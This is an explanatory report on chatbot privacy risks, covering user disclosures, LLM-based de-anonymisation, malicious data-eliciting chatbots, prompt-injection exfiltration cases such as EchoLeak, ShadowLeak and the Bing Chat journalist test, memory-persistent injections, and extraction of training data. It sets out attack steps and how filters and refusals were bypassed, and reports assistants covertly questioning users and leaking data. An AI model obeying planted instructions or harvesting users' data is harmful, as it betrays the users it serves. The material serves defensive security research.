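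Karnam and colleagues found information about businesses and projects about as often as information about health. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes people pasting in a whole table for analysis or copying in messages from colleagues and clients. One WildChat user gave the chatbot a work email that named a business contact and the price they had just agreed. But these studies don't distinguish trade secrets from harmless project descriptions. They also provide little information about employer-provided accounts, which Microsoft's researchers left out of their sample. Chatbots could therefore hold much more company data than these studies suggest.

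Credentials appear in a small share of messages, but Zaman and Garimella's rate still works out to a large total, about 8,000 messages. Nobody tested whether the passwords and keys worked, and some were probably usernames or old keys.

### Who donates and who doesn't

None of these studies has a sample as complete as the one a thief would get by breaking into a provider's servers, which hold everyone's chats. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and more than three-quarters of the users in the four-country sample were under 35. Someone hiding an affair or a lawsuit is unlikely to sell researchers their chat history for $5, and those who do may delete the worst parts first. Donated histories therefore probably understate how often people share their most damaging secrets, and the focus on heavy users may exaggerate how much the average person reveals.

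Chatbot companies can sample chats from all their users, but their published studies mostly count topics. Microsoft's researchers removed identifiers and then worked from short summaries of each chat. This protects users, but it makes the largest datasets the least useful for studying the names, account numbers and passwords that people share.

### What users think they share

Asking people what they share takes less work than reading their chats. In Karnam and colleagues' survey, 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a student who had told ChatGPT about fears and insecurities that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

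People can't report a disclosure they didn't notice, though. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, one participant hadn't realised that an address or a date of birth might be sensitive. *Disclose with Care* (2026) compared what people thought they had revealed to an interview chatbot with what software detected in their answers, and the two didn't match. Zaman and Hoque cite earlier research in which most users wrongly assumed that what they typed stayed within that one chat.

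### What a log reveals without stating it

Chat logs also contain clues about users that they didn't mean to give. A question about school holidays suggests that the user has children, and a question about a tax form suggests which country they live in and perhaps what type of job they have. Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model could infer from such clues. They removed every message in which their software detected that a user had stated an age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, and asked Llama to guess three traits from the rest.

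It guessed the right country for about 81% of the 1,057 users. Language helped, since someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to live in Brazil than in the other three countries. It got gender right for about 76%, only modestly better than the 66% it would have got by guessing "male" every time. It chose the right age bracket, out of four, about half the time. When it was right about country or gender, the first 5% of a user's messages was usually enough.

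The mistakes followed stereotypes. Llama treated technical skill as a sign of being male and Western, and misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A scammer who used these guesses to choose victims would waste many attempts. But Llama 3.3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could infer now.

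The researchers also compared the ChatGPT histories and Google searches of 212 Indian donors. The ChatGPT histories were better for guessing education and voting preference, but worse for guessing religion and income.

### Putting a name to anonymous text

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the summary. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

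These users were easier to find than most because they weren't hiding who they were. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try to unmask anonymous accounts on the site, but they did test the agent on interviews, which are closer to chat logs. An AI had asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work, and Anthropic had published the interviews with some details removed. The agent tried to identify 33 of these scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged that nine of the names were right but couldn't confirm them.

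The researchers also built a method for matching people in bulk. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

1. A model reads everything a user has written and extracts details that might identify them, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest candidates.
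3. A model compares the candidates and chooses the best one, or none.
4. A stronger model checks the choice and rates its confidence, and the attacker discards any match below a chosen level.

With the level set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the method found 45% of the people. Matching by similarity alone found 4%, and an older statistical technique found 0.1%. Everyone in this test had an account on the site, so a real attacker would do worse if many of the people had none.

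People who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers compared two sets of Reddit posts by the films users discussed, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of matches correct. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has probably given it far more than ten such details.

Re-identification matters when someone has removed the names from chats, for example before selling them or releasing them for research. A thief who copies logs from a provider will often get the account's email address too, and then won't need to re-identify the user.

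### A worked example

Suppose that this time the woman with the hospital bill doesn't attach the PDF, and over ten messages she never gives her name, address or age.

| What she writes | What she states | What a reader can infer | What a thief could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks whether she owes the full $2,340 for a colonoscopy | The procedure and the price | She probably lives in the United States | A fake bill for the right amount |
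| 2. Says her insurer refused to pay because of her Crohn's disease | A chronic illness | She needs regular treatment | Fake cures; extortion if she keeps the illness private |
| 3. Asks for a payment plan because she has $600 until the 28th | Her savings and her payday | She may accept a bad loan | A loan scam in the week before payday |
| 4. Asks for a letter to the hospital, which she names | Where she had treatment | Her city | Impersonating the hospital |
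| 5. Says she can only phone after her last class | When she is free | She is probably a teacher | Choosing when to call |
| 6. Asks how to stop coaching the school's rowing team | Her role at the school | Her name, if few local schools row and one lists its coaches | Connecting all the other details to a person |
| 7. Asks how to hide the bill from her husband | A marriage and a secret | She might pay to keep it hidden | Extortion |
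| 8. Asks whether the school can dismiss her for taking sick days | A dispute at work | The school may not know about her illness | Extortion; a fake offer of legal help |
| 9. Pastes an error message that contains her login for the hospital's payment site | A username and password | She may use the same password elsewhere | Account takeover, until she changes it |
| 10. Pastes a colleague's email recommending a lawyer | The colleague's name, email address and phone number | Which school she works at | A second victim |

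The last column is guesswork, because none of these studies looked at what thieves do with chats. The password has the most obvious use, but only until she changes it, whereas she can't change her illness. The messages about the rowing team and the lawyer could identify her, though she probably wouldn't think of either as sensitive. A filter that deleted names, phone numbers and passwords would not remove the mention of the rowing team.

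### Why cheap reading makes bulk logs more valuable

Thieves have long been able to search a million stolen chats for anything with a fixed format, such as card numbers, email addresses and many kinds of access key. But they had to read the chats to find a hidden illness or a dispute with an employer, and that took too long to be worthwhile unless the victim was rich or famous.

Mollaeefar and colleagues' study shows how much cheaper it has become to process large numbers of chats. A freely available model running on a single graphics card processed all 100,342 chats in about 219 hours. A person spending two minutes on each chat would need more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work.

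This matters because the most valuable items are rare. The researchers rated only 247 findings as critical, a level that covers working credentials, health records of identifiable people and data about children. That is about one for every 400 chats. A thief could have a model find those chats, read only the results, and then spend a few dollars identifying the writers who look most promising. The model wouldn't need to be very accurate, since it could miss a third of the valuable chats and still be useful to the thief.

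Some chatbots save personal details from chats as memories, so a thief who copies the memories can get those details without reading the chats. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users and found health-related information in 41% of them, although they rated most entries as posing no privacy risk. In over 95% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. One entry, which the researchers altered to protect the user, recorded that a 52-year-old ran a family farm and attended a local programme for severe depression.

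## Experiments in which assistants ask for user data or pass it on

People reveal a good deal to chatbots unprompted. An attacker who can influence a chatbot's behaviour can also make it ask the user for a name or a password, or have it collect private data it already has access to and send them out. Researchers have made chatbots do both, though few of their tests measured how often the attacks worked.

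### The Bing Chat test

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat coax out a journalist's name by writing instructions into a web page as an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, so it read the comment too. The researchers kept the page on their own computer.

In the published session, the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked what they wrote about and whether they used their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community, with a scrambled version of the name in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. Sending the name through a web search instead would not have required a click.

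The hidden instructions gave Bing Chat a goal but no method, so it came up with the small talk, the order of the questions and the bait itself. It kept to the goal for the whole conversation, and would ask again later if the user didn't give a name the first time. Microsoft had a filter that ended the chat when a user typed certain manipulative prompts, but similar text got past the filter when Bing Chat read it on a page.

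Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could make a well-known assistant patiently question its user. They gave no success rate, and researchers who play the victim know which answers will keep the conversation going, so the test does not show how many real people would answer.

### A trial with 502 people

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) studied that question with real people. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and at first told them only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Of the 600 who finished, 502 passed the quality checks. At the end, the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

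Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots, chosen at random. The researchers built the chatbots by pairing each of three freely available models with each of four system prompts. The benign chatbots had ordinary instructions. The direct ones asked for personal information at every turn. The "user-benefit" ones answered the user's question before asking for anything. The "reciprocal" ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

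| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Conversations in which participants seemed uncomfortable | Confirmed cases of false details (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | No figure | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | None reported | 4 |

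More than 90% of the people who talked to the prying chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those shown a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. More than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request, against 6% of those who saw the form.

The software that counted disclosures looked for 103 kinds of personal information and gave a hobby the same weight as a card number. Participants mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. A thief couldn't do much with a hobby alone, but Lermen and colleagues identified people from details no more sensitive than these.

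The false details matter more to an attacker than the totals. One participant said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and others gave it an invented name or only a vague location. The researchers confirmed false answers by comparing them with participants' Prolific records, so they could check only basic facts such as age and country. The low number of confirmed lies to the benign chatbots means little, since they seldom asked for anything. But the reciprocal chatbots asked about as often as the direct ones and got far fewer confirmed lies, and participants trusted them about as much as the benign ones. Someone collecting data in bulk might accept many false answers to get more data, but someone who wants to unmask one journalist needs the true name and would do better with a sympathetic chatbot.

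The chatbots took little skill to build. All three models refused when the researchers told them to ask for personal information, but complied once the system prompt gave them a role in which such questions seemed normal. Two of the models were small enough to run without a server. The largest model collected the most information, partly because it asked several questions at once, which annoyed some people. The Mistral model tended to stop asking for personal information after two or three exchanges and only answer questions.

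An attacker who runs the chatbot receives the answers directly as the user types them, so the hard part is attracting users. Zhan and colleagues point out that platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, with over 3 million custom chatbots, let almost anyone publish one, but a listing among 3 million doesn't bring many visitors by itself. Their own participants came because the study paid them $4. Those people may have been unusually open because they knew they were in a study, or unusually guarded because few had a pressing reason to answer. Someone who wants help with a hospital bill has a much stronger reason to tell a chatbot who their insurer is.

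### EchoLeak

An attacker can skip the conversation if the assistant already has access to something worth taking. This kind of theft has four steps:

1. Text written by the attacker enters the model's context.
2. The model follows the instructions in that text.
3. It picks out private data from whatever else it can read.
4. Some outgoing channel carries the data to the attacker.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good example because researchers had to get past several separate safeguards. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyzed it step by step in *EchoLeak*.

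| Step | What happened | What should have stopped it | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text enters | Copilot retrieved the email while answering the employee's question | A barrier between outside emails and internal documents | Copilot put both into the same context |
| The model obeys | Copilot followed instructions in the email | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email read like a normal request to a colleague |
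| It selects data | Copilot put sensitive details from its context into a web address | Limits on what Copilot could read | It could read whatever the employee could |
| The address reaches the screen | Copilot included the address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| The data leave | The address belonged to an image, so the employee's app tried to load it automatically | A rule that blocks images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |

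Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot. The instructions also made Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details in June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on them.

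As far as anyone knows, only researchers have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral overstate its importance when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use. It also wasn't the first demonstration of its kind, even in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, reported to Microsoft in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. EchoLeak was new because it worked without the user having to click a link.

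In both cases, Microsoft took four or five months to fix the flaw after learning of it. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it.

A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, when the user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email contained instructions that the user couldn't see. The agent followed them, found sensitive data in the inbox and put it in a web address that it then opened. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Since the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, the request might never appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring software. With EchoLeak, a careful security team could have looked for odd requests from employees' machines.

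### A study of each link in the chain

In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the attacker knew whom to write to. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who controls only a web page and has no access to the user's account, the system prompt or the chatbot's inner workings. The victim finds the page, perhaps through a search engine, and asks the chatbot to summarise it. The victim sees a harmless article, but the chatbot also reads instructions hidden in the page.

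One of the researchers' two experiments measured only whether a chatbot would follow the planted instructions, using a ChatGPT 5.3 model and prompts in Korean. It compared an older way of writing the instructions with the researchers' own. The older technique makes it look as if the chatbot has already finished the user's task, and it worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The researchers' technique makes the user's request and the start of the page look like a worked example, and the model then continues with the attacker's task. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%).

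Changing the wording alone made an attack that had nearly always failed succeed most of the time. A company that had tested its chatbot only with the older technique would have thought it fairly safe. But the new technique requires the attacker to predict what the victim will ask, which is easy when the request is "summarise this page" and much harder in the middle of a long conversation.

The other experiment tested the whole chain on ChatGPT 5.2, with an invented user whose date of birth was in the chatbot's memory. Because chatbots often refuse to put personal data into a web address, the page sent ChatGPT to a second page with text meant to overcome the refusal. ChatGPT then opened an address that contained the date of birth. The researchers' server logged all three requests within five seconds.

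Yang and colleagues present the full chain as a proof of concept and give no success rate for it. The 72% figure is not a substitute, because it comes from a different model version and covers only one step. The full chain also needed a second page, a way past the refusal and a working web tool.

### Instructions that stay in memory

The date of birth came from the assistant's memory, which makes memory a target. Memory can also help an attacker keep collecting data. If an injected instruction is saved there, the assistant may read it again in every later chat, even after the user has closed the page or deleted the email it came from.

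In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker's control over a chat application can survive a reset. They built the application on GPT-4 and gave it a simple notebook. The model read a planted instruction and saved part of it in the notebook. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the notebook and came under the attacker's control again. The planted instruction was harmless, telling the model to talk like a pirate, so the experiment didn't steal anything. In another test, the application fetched new instructions from a stand-in for the attacker's server before each reply. Together, the two techniques would let an attacker change what to look for from week to week.

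That application read its notes only when the user asked. Yang and colleagues assume a chatbot that receives its stored memories with every query, so the user wouldn't need to ask. The user would have to notice the planted note among the memories that ChatGPT saves without being asked, and deleting the chat wouldn't remove the note.

If an assistant has no memory, a successful injection gets the attacker one conversation and whatever the assistant can reach at that moment, but with memory it could cover months of conversations. The woman with the hospital bill might ask the assistant to summarise a malicious web page in March and not mention her illness until June. The attacker still needs a way to get the data out each time, though, and each request to an unfamiliar server is another chance for someone to notice.

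### Multiplying the chances

An attacker needs every step to work, so the chance of a theft is the product of the chances of the steps:

P(theft) = P(text enters) × P(model follows it) × P(private data selected) × P(data get out)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees who use an assistant like Copilot. The assistant reads the email for 40% of them, and the others never ask a question that brings it up. It follows the email's instructions in 30% of the cases where it reads them, finds something private in 75% of those, and sends it to the attacker in 90% of the cases where it finds something. The overall chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.081, which means 81 thefts among 1,000 employees. These percentages are invented, but they make it easy to compare defences.

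| Defence | Text enters | Model follows | Data selected | Data get out | Thefts per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 75% | 90% | 81 |
| Model trained to resist | 40% | 3% | 75% | 90% | 8.1 |
| Outgoing channel almost closed | 40% | 30% | 75% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Both | 40% | 3% | 75% | 1% | 0.09 |

Because the four chances multiply, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts thefts to a tenth. Defenders therefore gain the most by working on the chance they can push close to zero, which for most assistants is the last one.

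An attacker can also send many emails, since each costs little. If each email has an 8.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who receives ten has a 57% chance of losing data. With both defences in place, the risk from ten emails is about 0.1%.

### Detecting attacks or closing the exits

An injection detector has to recognise bad intent in ordinary language, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded like office mail. Combining several defences stops more attacks, but not all of them. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined three defences for chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. One screens what the user types, one marks retrieved documents as less trustworthy than the operator's instructions, and one checks the answer before the user sees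 it. On 5,080 test samples, with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B as the chatbots, the combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, compared with about 39% for the best single defence they tested.

That is a large improvement, but 11.3% is still about one attack in nine. The models are also old now. The researchers counted data as leaked when private text appeared in the chatbot's answer, which isn't theft if only the user sees it.

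The system also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, an assistant that read 10,000 documents, one of them malicious, would raise about 480 false alarms and catch at most one real attack. Injections built to steal data still seem to be rare on the public web, so most alarms would be false, and people soon learn to ignore them.

Closing the outgoing channel, for example by blocking images from unknown servers, doesn't depend on judging whether text is malicious, so it can keep data from leaking even if the model is completely fooled. Amazon did this after researchers found that its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, could leak data through links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped the assistant from displaying web addresses as links.

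Restrictions can make an assistant considerably less useful. For example, one that can't send email is less helpful to people who want help with their email. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the unusual type of link from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations. They note that this may make Copilot miss relevant information. That would be a problem for a salesperson whose customers all write from outside the company.

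Exceptions can also undermine a rule. Microsoft blocked images from unknown servers, but EchoLeak got around this through an approved service that would fetch anything. A rule in the user's browser would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the provider has to control what its own agents can open. Such rules also can't stop a chatbot from persuading a person to click a link, as Bing Chat tried to do, or protect someone who is talking to a chatbot that the attacker runs.

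Reddy and Gujral recommend combining several measures, and the formula supports this advice. They suggest filters, strict rules on outgoing requests, separating outside text from trusted text, and limiting what the assistant can read. Limiting access reduces the third factor in the formula, the chance that a fooled model finds anything worth sending. For example, an assistant that only summarises today's meetings doesn't need access to ten years of email.

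### Scores in the 2026 system cards

AI companies now publish figures on how well their models resist injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell from about 38 per 1,000 to 2. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the results to show any difference between models.

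The company generated its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra. A model will probably do better against the sort of attack it was trained on, so an outside test is more informative. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with safeguards switched on. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, take over systems and make unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

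Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported an extreme example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

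If each attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 79% after only eight tries. It took about 200, which suggests that some setups fail quickly and others hardly ever do, however often the attacker tries. For an attacker, it makes more sense to move on to another victim than to keep trying the same one. The coding result also shows that a model's resistance depends on how it is used, so letting the same model control a web browser carries a very different risk from using it to write code.

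According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test the company reported. But the card's summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Assistants can also leak data when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested its models in imitation workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked data at a rate of 14.1%, which fell to 8.8% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user. Astra leaked at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions but not its data leaks, probably because it is still only text for the model to interpret. If the software held back every outgoing message until the user approved it,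 the model's judgement would matter much less, though users who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them.

### What a success rate says about attackers

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose which attempts count towards the success rate. Yang and colleagues' 72% is a share of attempts in which a cooperative user had already asked for a summary of the right page. A real attacker first has to get the page in front of someone who uses a chatbot, asks the expected question and has something worth stealing within reach. The 72% doesn't account for these conditions, and any of them could make an attack not worth the trouble.

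Laboratory rates can also understate how often real attacks succeed. Researchers often stop once they have a working attack, whereas a criminal with money at stake can keep refining it. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests in the first half of 2026, and an attacker in December can use newer ones. Even a very low rate may be enough for someone who sends a million emails. At 0.09 thefts per 1,000, the rate in the best-defended case of the invented example, those emails would still produce 90 victims.

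The absence of known attacks is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. Microsoft runs Copilot and could check its own records for signs of EchoLeak attacks, so its statement that it found none is some evidence that none happened. The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence for assistants whose operators keep few logs, or for attacks like ShadowLeak that leave little trace on the victim's side.

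The effort an attack takes also matters. To use EchoLeak, an attacker had to find a gap in Microsoft's link filter and an approved service that would fetch outside addresses, and Microsoft could close both at any time. A stolen password for the targeted employee's account would have given access to the same emails without having to trick Copilot.

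## Experiments that recover user data from trained models and network traffic

If a company trains a model on users' chats, as the largest chatbot companies appear to do by default, an outsider may be able to get the model to repeat parts of them. Anyone who carries the traffic between a user and a chatbot can also look for patterns in the encrypted packets. Both methods work in experiments, but so far researchers have mostly recovered web pages, books and invented customer records from models, and traffic analysis has usually revealed a conversation's subject rather than its words.

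### Memorised and extractable text

A model has memorised a passage if training has made it give that passage an unusually high probability. The passage is extractable if someone can get the model to write it out. In the usual test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers take 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it writes the next 50 exactly.

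A model writes one token at a time, so its chance of reproducing the whole ending is the product of 50 separate chances:

P(ending | beginning) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model assigns each correct token a 99% probability, it reproduces a full 50-token ending about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, that falls to 0.5%. A model can therefore assign a high probability to each token of a passage and still rarely reproduce the passage in full.

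Even an exact match doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model can guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a model's results on its training data with its results on similar text it can't have seen. They gave an open model, OLMo 2, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens correctly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork.

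Cooper and colleagues found that, with books and a larger model, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of producing a passage could be enough to show that the model had memorised it. Nobody could make enough attempts to see such a passage appear. They therefore want to reserve "extractable" for text that a model has memorised and will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts, which is the only kind of much use to an attacker.

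Membership inference is a related attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It can help attackers tell extracted records from invented ones, since a model can make up convincing phone numbers and medical histories. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines how well it separates real training text from the rest. The presence of a record in the training data can also be private. If a clinic trained a chatbot only on messages from its HIV patients, anyone who could show that a man's message was among them would learn his diagnosis.

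The attack works poorly on large models, which see most texts only a few times during training. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest versions on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

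### From web pages to customers' chats

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that were rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from several models. They got some of this text from ChatGPT by making it repeat one word until it stopped behaving like a chatbot. Other work from this period found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more of the text that appears often in their training data.

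*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have extracted large parts of copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from commercial models with safeguards. Books are still vulnerable partly because popular ones are copied and quoted repeatedly across the web, whereas a user's hospital bill might appear in the training data once.

Personal details from the web may be harder to extract than early studies suggested. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three older models in 32 languages. When prompted with the text that came before each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number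 by a digit or two. Without such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Models tuned on customers' chats are a bigger worry. Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The model may go through these examples several times, which makes it more likely to memorise them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that the danger from general training data is overrated but the danger from fine-tuning is real.

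Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, started with medical and legal questions from Reddit. They added invented names, email addresses, cities and dates of birth, turned the questions into longer chats and fine-tuned models on them. Their attack starts with a person's name and ranks possible answers by how much the name raises each answer's probability. Ranking by probability alone would tend to give New York as everyone's city.

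Given only a person's name, the attack on a medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5 (an open Chinese model) had the right email address among its top 50 guesses 15.9% of the time. It succeeded 7.9% of the time even before fine-tuning, because many addresses resemble their owners' names. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuning raised the rate from 5.5% to 13.2%. The attack almost never recovered dates of birth. These rates are low for an attacker targeting one person, but the increases show that the models learned private information during fine-tuning. Larger models also leaked more. Fine-tuning raised the success rate for top-five email guesses by about 5 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

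An attacker who already has part of a record can extract data much more accurately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked bots that do jobs such as booking restaurants. These bots turn each conversation into a short summary of what the customer wants, such as the restaurant, time and phone number. When the attacker had no prior knowledge, at best 26% of the complete summaries that the attack picked out were real. This rose to over 70% when the attacker supplied part of a summary.

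The customers' messages were not recovered, because such a bot learns to write only summaries and replies. This is weak protection in general. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorise personal data that appears only in the input. Chatbots' replies also often repeat what users have told them.

None of these studies recovered real users' conversations from a deployed chatbot. Mireshghallah and Li describe several leaks of real chats, but in their discussion of trained models they cite no case in which a model reproduced real chats. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't publish the chats they train on, so if a model produced a conversation about a stranger's divorce, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was real.

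### Removing duplicates, names and individual influence

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, should reduce memorisation of passages copied across many web pages, but it can easily miss one phone number that appears in 200 different emails. *Unintended Memorization* also found that how often a personal detail appears poorly predicts whether a fine-tuned model memorises it.

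Companies can also remove personal details from the data before training. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with a widely used Microsoft tool, which missed nearly half the mentions of places and mistook some medicine doses for dates of birth. Training on the cleaned data also made the chatbot less useful. On medical tasks that needed personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor, it gave a usable reply only 64% of the time. In the other cases, it wrote placeholders such as "PERSON" where the details should have been.

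Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. During training, the developer limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. In the simplest version, for any possible outcome of training:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

The smaller ε is, the less the model can reveal about the record. With ε = 0.1, including the woman's hospital bill could make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without the bill. But if she has had 300 chats, the guarantee has to cover all of them together, which takes more noise. Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier research in which this method made models much less useful when set strongly enough to protect personal details.

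### What encrypted traffic gives away

The second method needs no access to the model's training data. Most chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, so the server sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. Encryption hardly changes the length of the text:

size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant

An observer who subtracts the constant gets the length of each token. If the tokens are 4, 7, 4 and 3 letters long, the reply might begin "Your insurer must pay" or "Some doctors also say". Far fewer sentences fit both the lengths and the subject of a whole reply. The time between packets gives further clues, because some tokens take the model longer to produce.

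The observer could be an internet provider, a government with access to its network or someone on the same Wi-Fi. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to find sentences that fit a sequence of token lengths. It reconstructed 27% of replies and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare responded by padding each piece of the reply with text of random length. Other providers also padded their traffic or sent tokens in batches, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective against these defences.

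Whisper Leak (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), an attack by two Microsoft researchers, tries to tell whether a conversation is about one chosen topic. It doesn't try to reconstruct the reply, and it can work even when a provider sends tokens in batches. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the replies, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

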